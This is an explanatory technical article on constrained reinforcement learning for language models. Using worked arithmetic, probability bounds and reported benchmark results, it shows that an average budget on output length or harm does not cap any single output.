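# Whether an average budget on a language model's outputs limits any single output

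## What is an average budget, and how does training enforce it?

An average budget is a limit on the mean of some quantity over many outputs of a language model. The quantity may be output length, a score for how harmful the outputs are, or a measure of how far the model has drifted from an earlier version. Developers impose such budgets during training, for example to reduce computing bills or make dangerous advice rarer. But a user receives one output at a time, and how much the budget restricts that output depends on what training limits and how it applies the limit.

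### Prompts, outputs and policies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A user or a training program supplies a prompt, and the model continues it one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. The complete continuation is the output. Many papers call it a response, and Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a completion.

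At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, such a rule is called a policy and written π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the output. The same prompt can lead to many different outputs, some much longer or more harmful than others.

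In each step of reinforcement learning, the training program draws some prompts, has the model write one or more outputs for each, and scores every output. These scored outputs are the batch. The score, or reward, may come from checking whether a mathematical answer is right, or from a second network trained to predict human preferences. The program then compares each output's reward with the average. If the average reward is 0.25, an output with reward 1 has an "advantage" of 0.75 and an output with reward 0 has an advantage of −0.25. The update raises the probabilities of the tokens in the first output and lowers those in the second. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) interprets all policy gradient methods this way. Common versions also cap the size of a step. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the cap typically stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved about 20% from its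 value when the model wrote the output.

This procedure shifts the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, based on the outputs that happen to be in the batch. It does not determine what the model will write for a given prompt.

### Four levels of limit

Let c(x, y) measure the quantity to limit in output y to prompt x, and let B be the budget. For length, c(x, y) is the number of tokens in y. An instruction such as "keep outputs below 2,000 tokens" can mean four different things.

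| Limit | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget | The mean cost over all prompts and outputs stays within B | E[c(x, y)] ≤ B |
| Limit on the batch mean | The mean cost of the n outputs in one batch stays within B | (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n ≤ B |
| Per-prompt limit | For each prompt separately, the mean cost of its outputs stays within B | E[c(x, y) given x] ≤ B, for every x |
| Per-output limit | The cost of every single output stays within B | c(x, y) ≤ B, for every x and every y |

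The E in the first row stands for an expectation, a mean that weights each prompt and each output by its probability. Nobody can compute it directly, because there are far too many possible outputs to list, so a training program uses the batch mean as an estimate. Because of sampling error, the batch mean can be over the budget while the expectation is under it, or the other way round. A per-prompt limit could instead apply to some other statistic of the outputs to a prompt, but the mean is the simplest case.

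A batch of outputs can meet a budget on average even when one prompt's mean or a single output exceeds it. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and the model writes two outputs to an easy prompt, of 600 and 900 tokens, and two to a hard one, of 1,500 and 4,000. The batch mean is 1,750, which is within the budget. The mean is 750 for the easy prompt but 2,750 for the hard one, so on this evidence the policy breaks a per-prompt limit. The 4,000-token output is twice the per-output limit.

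If every output is within the budget, so is the mean for every prompt, and if the mean for every prompt is within the budget, so is the mean over all prompts. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, made the second point for decision problems in general, noting that a limit that holds from every starting state also holds on average for any mixture of starting states, but that the reverse is not always true. For a language model, the prompt is the starting state.

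### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to train under an average budget is the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimization under constraints. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most B. The method folds the constraint into the objective with the help of a number λ, the multiplier, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · (E[c(x, y)] / B − 1)

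Here r is the reward, and the bracket is positive when the policy exceeds the budget and negative when it stays below. If an opponent chooses λ to minimize L, it can lower L without limit by increasing λ whenever the policy exceeds the budget. When the policy is within the budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the expected reward. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

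Training approximates this contest by alternating between two steps. In the first it holds λ fixed and improves the policy. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so L is also the expected value of a score that belongs to each output on its own:

r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) / B − 1)

The score is the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, with the cost measured relative to the budget. Because the score includes the constraint, methods for ordinary, unconstrained reinforcement learning can maximize it, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. When the cost is length, with multiplier λ and budget B, each extra token lowers the score by λ/B, whether the output has 600 tokens or 4,000.

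The second step adjusts the price. The program takes the mean cost of the current batch, c̄, and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c̄ / B − 1))

where η is a small step size. If the batch mean is over the budget, the multiplier rises and cost weighs more heavily in the next policy step. If it is under, the multiplier falls. It stops at zero, because a negative multiplier would pay the model for running up costs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use this rule for token budgets, with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.01 and a ceiling on λ. The same two-step scheme appears well outside language models, for instance in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026).

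A simpler approach keeps the penalty's weight fixed during training. The designer then has to guess which weight will produce the desired average, and the right weight changes as the model learns. With the multiplier, the designer sets the budget instead, and the updates adjust the weight to meet it.

### One update with four outputs

The batch from above has outputs of 600, 900, 1,500 and 4,000 tokens and a budget of 2,000. Its mean divided by the budget is 1,750 / 2,000 = 0.875, so the bracket in the update equals −0.125. If the multiplier is 0.1 and the step size is 0.01, the new multiplier is 0.1 − 0.00125 = 0.09875. Training then penalizes length slightly less, even though one output is twice the budget. After 80 such batches in a row, the multiplier would reach zero and training would no longer penalize length.

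A batch of four outputs of 2,100 tokens each also has a mean 5% over budget, so the multiplier rises by 0.0005, even though no single output is more than 5% over. The update doesn't depend on how the tokens are spread across the batch. All batches of four outputs that total 7,000 tokens, for example, have the same effect on the multiplier.

As long as the multiplier is above zero, the policy step still penalizes the longest output for its length, but the effect depends on the rewards. The table gives the scores at λ = 0.1 in two cases, one where all four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and one where only the longest is right and the others earn 0.

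| Output length | Cost relative to budget | Score if all are right | Score if only the longest is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −0.70 | 1.070 | 0.070 |
| 900 | −0.55 | 1.055 | 0.055 |
| 1,500 | −0.25 | 1.025 | 0.025 |
| 4,000 | +1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Mean | −0.125 | 1.0125 | 0.2625 |

When all the answers are correct, the longest output scores below the mean, and training makes it less probable. When only the longest output is correct, it scores far above the mean, and training makes it more probable, even if it is twice the budget. The batch can still be within the budget on average.

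### What the update secures over time

The update rule also yields a guarantee for a whole training run, and the derivation is short. Each step changes λ by at least η · (c̄ / B − 1); it can be more only because of the stop at zero. Adding up K steps and dividing by ηK shows that the average relative excess over the budget is at most

(λ at the end − λ at the start) / (η · K)

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), which concerns teams of learning agents, proves a bound of this form. With a step size of 0.01, a run of 300 steps and a multiplier that climbs from 0 to 0.15, the excess is at most 0.15 / 3, or 5% of the budget. As long as the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of steps, the bound shrinks towards zero. (A ceiling on λ spoils the argument whenever the multiplier hits it.)

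This guarantee applies to the average of the batch means over the whole training run, which includes every intermediate policy, even those that nobody will ever deploy. Individual batch means may vary widely. Because the multiplier accumulates past violations, it tends to adjust late, and the cost then oscillates around the budget, a weakness that *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) aims to reduce. If training settles, the final policy meets the budget in expectation, which guarantees only the first of the four levels and none of the stricter ones.

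### Where average constraints come from

Average constraints predate language models and come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and control, where one controller often has to serve several aims at once. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave a unified treatment, and its publisher, Routledge, lists low delay, low loss and high throughput as typical aims. A Markov decision process is a sequence of choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and the choice made in it. In the constrained version, choices have costs as well as rewards, and the goal is to find the highest expected reward among the policies whose expected costs stay under given thresholds. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) models text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the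 text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added.

A limit on the mean suits a queue with steady traffic, since one late packet among thousands matters little, but it can be a problem where a single violation matters more. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, an earlier paper in *Operations Research*, proved for a class of finite problems that K average constraints require random choice in at most K states. With a single constraint, the best policy may therefore choose randomly in one state between an action that is under the budget and one that is over it. The average over many choices meets the budget, even though the second action exceeds it every time it is chosen.

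Geibel raised the objection in 2006 with the example of a robot that must collect as many items as possible on one battery. A limit on expected energy use arguably makes no sense there, because the robot should never run out, or should do so only with some small permitted probability.

Training has still mostly used averages, mainly for a practical reason. An expectation can be estimated from samples: as Lambert shows for rewards, the mean over a batch approximates it. The same samples give the direction in which to change the policy, because the gradient of an expected score equals the expected value of the score times the gradient of the output's log-probability. Both facts also hold for costs, so an average budget adds one number per output and one multiplier to a procedure that developers already run. The highest cost in a batch, however, is only a lower bound on the highest cost the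 policy could produce. A language model gives nearly every token some probability at every step, so a literal per-output limit would cover outputs that no batch will ever contain.

The method has weaker theoretical support for large networks than for small decision problems. For constrained Markov decision processes in general, alternating between policy and multiplier updates reaches the best policy in the limit of infinite data, a result that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* takes from earlier work. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) points out that the training problem for neural networks is not convex, so the result is not certain to be optimal or to satisfy the constraint. The earlier result also assumes a free choice among all policies, while training can only reach those that one network's parameters can express. Hounie and colleagues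 add that a stricter limit in the same framework, a constraint on every training example, needs one multiplier per example instead of the single multiplier used for an average constraint.

Developers use an average budget for different reasons. Liu and colleagues wanted one for length, because it lets the model use more tokens on hard problems, which need them, than on easy ones. For harm, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, began with a limit on every response, found it "not straightforward using RL methods", and limited the expected cost instead.

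## Does a limit on the average limit any single output?

An average budget does not cap any single output. If the budgeted quantity cannot be negative, as with length, the budget limits how many outputs can far exceed it, though a rare output can still exceed it by any factor. If the quantity can be negative, the budget alone limits neither how many outputs exceed it nor by how much. Both results follow from simple arithmetic and hold even if training works perfectly.

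### Costs that cannot be negative

Let C be the length of a random output, μ its mean and a some large number of tokens. Outputs of a tokens or more contribute at least a · P(C ≥ a) to the mean, where P stands for probability. All other outputs contribute at least zero. So μ ≥ a · P(C ≥ a), and dividing by a gives

P(C ≥ a) ≤ μ / a

By Markov's inequality, if outputs average 2,000 tokens, at most 10% can reach 20,000 tokens and at most 1% can reach 200,000. The bound shrinks as the length grows but never reaches zero, so the budget rules out no length. To guarantee by this argument alone that at most 1% of outputs reach 20,000 tokens, a developer would have to cut the average budget from 2,000 tokens to 200.

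Only a strange policy reaches the 10% exactly, since the other 90% of its outputs must be empty. A version with a minimum length is more realistic. If every output has at least m tokens, the same argument applies to the tokens beyond m:

P(C ≥ a) ≤ (μ − m) / (a − m)

For m = 1,000 and a = 21,000, the bound is 1,000 / 20,000, or 5%. A policy that writes 1,000 tokens 95% of the time and 21,000 the other 5% reaches this bound. Its mean is 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 21,000 = 2,000, so it meets the budget exactly, yet one output in twenty is more than ten times the budget. If the long outputs are rarer, they can be even longer. With 99.9% of outputs at 1,000 tokens, the remaining 0.1% can have 1,001,000 tokens each.

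These are worst cases, not predictions. Suppose a model had a 1 in 2,000 chance of stopping after each token. Its outputs would also average 2,000 tokens, but only about one in 22,000 would reach 20,000 tokens. Both this policy and the previous one meet the same average budget.

A separate rule usually sets the maximum length of an output. Liu and colleagues, for example, cut outputs off at about 4,000 tokens in training and about 32,000 in evaluation. If the mean is 2,000 tokens, then by Markov's inequality up to half of all outputs could reach the lower cutoff and up to one in sixteen could reach the higher one.

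If the n outputs in a batch have a mean length of at most B tokens, their total length is at most nB, and one output can use all of it if the others are empty. In a batch of four with a budget of 2,000, the longest output can have 8,000 tokens, or 5,000 if the other three have 1,000 each. In a batch of 512 with the same budget, it can have just over a million. In a batch of one, the limit on the mean is also a limit on the output, and each output added to the batch raises the maximum length of a single output by B.

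Prompts can also share a budget unevenly. If one kind of question makes up 2% of all prompts, the mean length of its answers can reach 2,000 / 0.02 = 100,000 tokens before the overall mean goes over budget. The problem also arises when the budget varies from prompt to prompt. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train models that work on a task over many turns and read their budget in the prompt. They note that if training pools the constraints, a policy can break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Suppose half the tasks have a budget of 1,000 tokens and half have 10,000. A policy that spends 1,500 tokens on each task with the smaller budget and 5,000 on each task with the larger one is 50% over and 50% under, so its mean relative excess is zero even though it breaks every tight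 budget. Lamb and colleagues therefore give each budget its own constraint.

### Costs that can be negative

Markov's argument requires the other outputs to contribute at least zero to the mean, but some scores can be negative. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, measure how far fine-tuning (further training on new data) has damaged a model's safety. For each example in a safety dataset, they compare the log-probability of a safe answer before and after fine-tuning. The score is positive if the safe answer has become less likely and negative if it has become more likely, so improvements on some examples offset damage on others in the average.

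Suppose the budget is zero and any positive cost is a violation. Each of these policies has a mean cost of exactly zero:

| Most outputs | The rest | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 99% at +0.1 | 1% at −9.9 | 0.099 − 0.099 = 0 |
| 99% at −10 | 1% at +990 | −9.9 + 9.9 = 0 |

In the top row, nearly every output is a small violation, and a few very good outputs offset them. In the bottom row, one output in a hundred is a huge violation. More generally, for any fraction p below 1 and any size M, the mean is zero if a fraction p of outputs are at +M and the rest are at −pM / (1 − p).

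If the lowest possible cost is known, a limit on the average does limit the share of outputs with a high cost. Suppose no output costs less than −m and the mean is zero. Adding m to every cost makes them all non-negative, and Markov's inequality then gives P(C ≥ a) ≤ m / (a + m). In the bottom row m is 10, so at most 10 / 1,000 = 1% of outputs can reach +990, which is the share that does. This bound is useful only when the lowest cost is close to the budget. In Entesari and Fazlyab's measure, an example can improve by at most the loss it started with, which may be large for answers to which the original model gave a low probability. Even when the cost cannot be negative, a limit on the average does not limit any single output, as a two-value example of their own confirms.

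### What a known variance adds

A stronger bound is possible if the spread of the costs is known as well as their mean. Let σ be the standard deviation, and let Z = (C − μ) / σ be the number of standard deviations by which an output lies above the mean. Z has mean 0 and variance 1, so for any positive v the mean of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + v². Now consider the ratio

((1 + vZ) / (1 + v²))²

It is never negative, its mean is (1 + v²) / (1 + v²)² = 1 / (1 + v²), and it is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ v. Markov's inequality, applied to the ratio, then gives

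P(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²)

This is Cantelli's inequality, and the proof is from Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel's *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022). Cantelli published it in 1928, but according to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), it apparently goes back to work by Chebyshev in 1874. It doesn't require a lower bound on the cost, so it also covers costs that can be negative.

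For a mean of 2,000 tokens, the table shows the largest share of outputs that can reach 20,000.

| Standard deviation | v | Largest share at 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 4,000 | 4.5 | 4.7% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 10% |

At a standard deviation of 6,000, Cantelli's bound equals Markov's, and for anything wider Markov's is the better of the two.

Ion and colleagues also show that for each v exactly one distribution of Z attains the bound. In that distribution, Z is v with probability 1 / (1 + v²) and −1/v otherwise. The policy with outputs of 1,000 and 21,000 tokens has this form. Its standard deviation is about 4,359 tokens, so its long outputs are 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. No policy with the same mean and standard deviation produces outputs of 21,000 tokens more often. If the distribution has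 a single peak, the bound for large deviations drops to four ninths of Cantelli's, for example from 1.2% to 0.5% at nine standard deviations. But a model that answers easy prompts briefly and hard ones at length may well have two peaks.

An average budget does not control the variance, so none of this helps unless something else does. The variance is also hard to measure in the cases that matter, because rare outputs account for most of it. For example, a sample of 20 outputs from the policy above has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no long output. All 20 then have 1,000 tokens, and the estimated variance is zero.

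### Why an optimizer uses the slack

Using an average budget very unevenly across outputs can be the best policy available, so training may favor policies like those described so far.

Suppose a model can answer a question in 500 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or in 5,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The budget is a mean of 2,000. If the model gives the long answer with probability q, the mean length is

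500 · (1 − q) + 5,000 · q = 500 + 4,500q

and the accuracy is 0.6 + 0.3q. Accuracy rises with q, so the best policy spends the whole budget. It sets 500 + 4,500q = 2,000, which gives q = 1/3 and an accuracy of 70%. One answer in three is then two and a half times the budget, and no answer is anywhere near 2,000 tokens. A per-output limit of 2,000 would rule out the long answer and leave accuracy at 60%. The ten points between the two are what the violations earn.

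Using the multiplier leads to the same result. With the score from the previous section, reward minus λ times the cost relative to the budget, the short answer earns 0.6 + 0.75λ on average and the long one 0.9 − 1.5λ. The two are equal at λ = 2/15 ≈ 0.133, where both score 0.7. The long answer scores higher when λ is below that value, and the short one does when λ is above it. The one-in-three mixture is optimal only when λ is exactly 2/15, and the updates to λ stop only when the mean length is 2,000.

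Liu and colleagues set the length cost in the score to zero for any output within the budget. They found that the plain cost kept rewarding shorter answers and drove the model to extremely short ones. In the example, this change moves the balancing price to 0.2, since the short answer now scores 0.6 and the long one scores 0.9 − 1.5λ. The mixture of short and long answers stays the same, because their multiplier still responds to the plain mean length, which is 2,000 only if a third of the answers are long.

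With many different prompts, the optimizer can meet an average budget with little randomization by giving long answers to some prompts and short answers to others. Suppose three questions are equally common, and the long answer raises accuracy by 50 percentage points on the first, 30 on the second and 10 on the third. Accuracy is highest within the budget when the model always gives the long answer to the first question and short answers to the other two, for a mean of (5,000 + 500 + 500) / 3 = 2,000 tokens. Every answer to the first question then exceeds the budget by 3,000 tokens. This is arguably what a developer wants from a length budget. If the budget limited average harm instead, the same optimization would concentrate violations on the prompts where they increase reward the most.

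There is some evidence that language models trained this way use their whole budget. *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025) limits the share of responses in which the model uses voting, which takes more computation. On the training prompts, the share followed the budget almost exactly, both for correct responses and for all responses. This evidence concerns only how often the model uses voting, which is what the budget limited.

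The one-in-three mixture is an instance of a general result on constrained Markov decision processes. With K average constraints, an optimal policy needs to randomize in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) states a similar result for problems with countably many states and discounted rewards, where M constraints require at most M more actions than a policy without randomization uses. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves that, with a single constraint, the optimal policy for its monitoring problem is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies. In the example with one question, those two policies are "always short" and "always long".

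Banning randomization would not solve the problem. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) describe a rover that has to cross a cave through one of two tunnels, with an expected damage of at most 5. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would cause 10 damage. The rover gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time, so the expected damage in A is 8 if the reading indicates rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The two readings are equally likely, so always taking A has an expected damage of (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. In a simplified version of the problem, this policy is optimal. It involves no randomization, but in half of all runs it sends the rover into A when the expected damage there is 8, even though the other tunnel is free of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction"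 and trace it to the way the problem is formulated, so a better algorithm for the same problem would not remove it.

Sometimes exceeding the limit in individual runs doesn't increase the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a process that at each step either continues, adding one unit of reward and one of damage, or stops. When expected damage is limited to c, the paper's optimal policy continues with probability c / (1 + c). For c = 5 that is 5/6 at every step, so about a third of runs end with more than 5 units of damage and 2.6% end with 20 or more. A policy that continues five times and then stops never exceeds 5 units, but it has the same mean reward and mean damage, so an optimizer under the average constraint has no reason to prefer it.

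Tightening an average budget to keep every run within a limit can sacrifice far more reward than limiting each run directly. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two steps and a budget B. The first step uses either B or nothing, with equal probability. In the second, the policy can take a rewarded action that uses B. The optimal policy under the average budget takes this action half the time, regardless of how much the first step used. Its average use is B/2 + B/2 = B, but it uses 2B in a quarter of runs. Preventing these overruns would require lowering the average budget to B/2. The first step already uses that much on average, so the policy could never take the action and would earn nothing. A policy that tracks its use could instead take the action whenever the first step used nothing, earning as much as the original policy without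 ever exceeding B. McMahan and Zhu also prove that randomization is never needed to maximize expected reward under a limit on every run, because replacing each random choice with whichever of its possible actions has the highest expected reward neither raises the most a run can use nor lowers the policy's expected reward.

### The exception at exactly zero

An average constraint limits every output if it requires the mean excess over a threshold to be zero. For a threshold t, define an output's excess as max(C − t, 0), which is the amount by which C exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. An output with probability p and excess e adds p · e to the mean, and no other output can add a negative amount to cancel it. So if the mean excess is exactly zero, no output with positive probability exceeds t.

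Castellano and colleagues use this step in a proof. They define a failure signal that is 1 when a run has exceeded its damage limit and 0 otherwise, then replace the requirement that it never be 1 with the requirement that its expected total be zero. The result also applies to the constraints that Hounie and colleagues impose, which are stricter than average constraints because they must hold on all examples except a set with probability zero. This is equivalent to requiring that the mean excess be zero.

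Liu and colleagues' method uses the excess only in the score for each output. Its multiplier follows the plain mean length, not the mean excess, so a short output still cancels a long one. If the multiplier followed the mean excess with a budget of zero, it would rise whenever any output in the batch was too long and would never fall. In the example with two answers, it would climb past 0.2, after which the short answer would always score higher.

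Even then, training might not bring the mean excess to zero. Liu and colleagues cap the multiplier so that a correct answer of any length always scores above a wrong one that is within budget. With such a cap, if only a long answer solves a problem, that answer remains the best choice at any multiplier the method allows. A language model also gives nearly every continuation some probability, so a model that simply samples its tokens would still have at least a tiny mean excess.

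With any positive tolerance, a limit on the mean excess restricts how often long outputs occur but sets no maximum length. If the mean excess may be as large as ε, an output can exceed the threshold by M with probability ε / M, for any M larger than ε. Take a threshold of 2,000 tokens and a tolerance of 20, which is 1% of the threshold. One output in a hundred can then have 4,000 tokens, or one in a thousand can have 22,000, or one in a million can have about 20 million. By Markov's inequality, these are the largest shares the tolerance allows. The limit is still considerably stricter than a plain average budget of 2,000 tokens, which lets short outputs offset long ones and so allows up to 9.1% of outputs to reach 22,000 tokens.

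### Why more data does not close the gap

Separately from the problem above, a batch mean differs from the true mean because of sampling error. For independent outputs, the typical error is σ / √n. The policy with outputs of 1,000 and 21,000 tokens has σ ≈ 4,359, so with 512 outputs the error is about 193 tokens, nearly 10% of the budget. A policy that meets the budget exactly could therefore easily produce a batch mean of 2,150. With 51,200 outputs, the error falls to about 19 tokens.

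Entesari and Fazlyab's method would meet its constraint if it could compute exact values, but errors of this sort can make it break the constraint when it relies on small batches. They suggest tightening the constraint by a small buffer. A developer could likewise aim for an average of 1,900 tokens instead of 2,000. That guards against a true mean above 2,000, but it barely changes the limit on single outputs. The largest possible share of outputs at 20,000 tokens drops from 10% to 9.5%.

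With unlimited data, the batch mean would equal the true mean of 2,000 tokens, and the developer would know for certain that the policy meets its budget, but one output in twenty would still have 21,000 tokens.

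## How long can single outputs be when a token budget is met on average?

Single outputs can be many times longer than the average. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) measured a model whose outputs averaged about 3,100 tokens. One in a hundred was longer than 18,000 tokens, and a few reached the 65,536-token limit. That study set no average budget. For models trained to meet an average budget, researchers have mostly published mean lengths, and on new problems even the means often exceed the budget.

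### How LACONIC penalizes long outputs

Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with LACONIC, the source of the multiplier update used so far. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. For an output of L tokens and a budget of B, the score is

r − λ · max(0, (L − B) / B)

where the clipping at zero prevents the drift towards extremely short answers described earlier. Without it, one small model's mean length fell below 10 tokens early in training and its accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%, though both later recovered.

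The ceiling that Liu and colleagues put on the multiplier keeps a right answer of any length above a wrong one within the budget, which scores zero. That requires 1 − λ(L − B)/B > 0, or λ < B / (L − B). The condition is strictest for the longest output that training allows, Lmax, so they set the ceiling at

B / (Lmax − B)

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, the ceiling is 1. Even at that ceiling, a right answer of 3,000 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 3,900 tokens scores 0.05, while a short wrong answer scores zero. The method is therefore designed to allow overruns that produce right answers.

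At the ceiling, the penalty for each token above the budget is 1 / (Lmax − B), which is 1/2,000 here. If training allowed outputs of 32,000 tokens, the penalty could be at most 1/30,000 per token. Allowing longer outputs thus lowers the maximum penalty per token. In some runs with a budget of 1,500, Liu and colleagues set the ceiling at 0.3 or 0.15, well below the 0.6 that the formula gives.

The penalty's effect also depends on the other outputs to the same prompt. Training subtracts the prompt's mean score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has two correct outputs, of 2,200 and 3,000 tokens. Their scores differ only by the length penalty, and the division cancels λ, so the shorter one is one standard deviation above the mean whether λ is 0.5 or 0.005. On a problem that only long outputs solve, the difference in reward between right and wrong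 outputs outweighs the penalty. This pushes the model to use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones.

### Mean lengths on new problems

During training, the mean output length settled near each budget that Liu and colleagues tried. They then tested the models on four mathematics benchmarks. Outputs were longest on AIME 2024, a high-school competition. The table shows mean lengths in tokens. The first two base models have 1.5 billion parameters and the third has 8 billion.

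| Base model | Budget | AIME 2024 | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Mean of the four | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 2,000 | 3,976 | 1,556 | 1,869 | 2,448 | 2,462 | 23% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,750 | 3,803 | 1,516 | 2,059 | 2,261 | 2,410 | 38% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,500 | 3,458 | 1,353 | 1,582 | 2,084 | 2,119 | 41% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,000 | 2,665 | 1,049 | 1,189 | 1,669 | 1,643 | 64% |
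| DeepSeek-1.5B | 1,500 | 5,140 | 1,636 | 1,638 | 3,241 | 2,914 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 1,643 | 792 | 783 | 1,166 | 1,096 | 10% |

The budget shortened outputs. Before training, DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 5,176 tokens across the four benchmarks, with 51.1% accuracy. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, its accuracy was 50.3%, but its outputs to AIME problems averaged almost twice the budget. The overall mean could still meet the budget. In a mix of only AIME and MATH problems, it would stay within 2,000 tokens if AIME problems made up at most 18%.

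Across the four benchmarks together, even the mean exceeds the budget. This is a separate failure, since training adjusts the mean only on the training prompts, and a different mix of prompts has a different mean. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's mean output length exceeded the budget on all four benchmarks. The mean can also fall well below the budget. A LACONIC-trained version of the same model averaged 497 tokens on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which is less than half of the smallest budget in the table.

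Some of the excess may come from the cap on single outputs, which was about 4,000 tokens in training but 32,000 in the tests. In training, an output that would have run to 20,000 tokens adds only 4,000 to the batch total, so the rest has no effect on the multiplier. In the tests, DeepSeek-1.5B's outputs on AIME averaged 5,140 tokens, which is longer than any single output could be in training.

Liu and colleagues list the single global budget as a limitation because it may not suit a particular prompt. One response is to set a separate budget for each prompt.

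### LEASH begins with a limit on every output

In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) first formulate their constraint as a limit on the length of every output. They replace it with a limit on the mean length because they consider the per-output limit hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. As in LACONIC, the multiplier depends on the mean length of the batch, so short outputs still offset long ones.

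The scoring differs from LACONIC's, which gives a long wrong answer a lower score than a short one. Here, a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the penalty again applies only above the target, and the algorithm clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. A wrong answer already scores −1, so its score stays the same however long it is. If the model gets every sampled answer to a problem wrong, all the scores are equal and that problem does not push the model toward shorter outputs.

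Li and colleagues report that, with a target of about 4,000 tokens, nearly 100% of training outputs met the limit by the end of training. By then, the training mean was near 2,000 tokens and the multiplier was close to zero. The average limit therefore worked almost like a per-output limit on the training problems. But on four mathematics competitions, the same model averaged 5,873 tokens, more than 40% above the target, and its mean exceeded the target on every one. A 4-billion-parameter model with a target of about 8,000 tokens averaged 12,042.

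The cap cannot explain much of this, because it was about 32,000 tokens in both training and testing. The change of problems is therefore the likelier cause, although sampling was also less random in testing than in training.

A method without a multiplier can still depend on batch averages. In *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a model to shorten its outputs whenever its mean accuracy on a batch is close enough to the original model's, and otherwise train it for accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of elementary arithmetic problems, accuracy fell on 20% of the problems whose outputs became shorter and rose on 24% of them.

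### How lengths are distributed around the mean

We can infer little about single outputs from their mean length alone. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's outputs on AIME averaged 3,976 tokens. No output could exceed 32,000 tokens, so the share over the budget must have been at least (3,976 − 2,000) / (32,000 − 2,000), or 6.6%, and could have been as high as 100%.

Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues report only mean lengths for their tests. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) also report only means in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, which compares several methods of length control. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting every accuracy result with the cap on output length, the median and high percentiles of length, the share of outputs that reached the cap, and the stopping conditions.

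In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026) report most of these figures for models trained with a length penalty but no average budget. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 1,379 mathematics and science questions. Their main model's outputs had a median length of about 5,018 tokens and a mean of 6,963, and 12.4% reached the cap of 16,384. The 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles all equal the cap, so we can't tell from them how long the outputs would have been without it. The outputs at the cap account for about 29% of all tokens. Outputs may have reached the cap partly because the penalty applies only to correct answers.

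A higher token limit shows more of the tail of output lengths. In Chen's study, which had a 65,536-token limit, three models each answered 500 competition problems 30 times, for 45,000 outputs in total. The means in this table are calculated from the total token counts.

| Model | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Outputs at the cap, of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 630 | 463 | 2,039 | 6 |
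| Nemotron Nano 9B | 3,070 | 1,890 | 18,096 | 9 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 3,820 | 2,249 | 22,804 | 16 |

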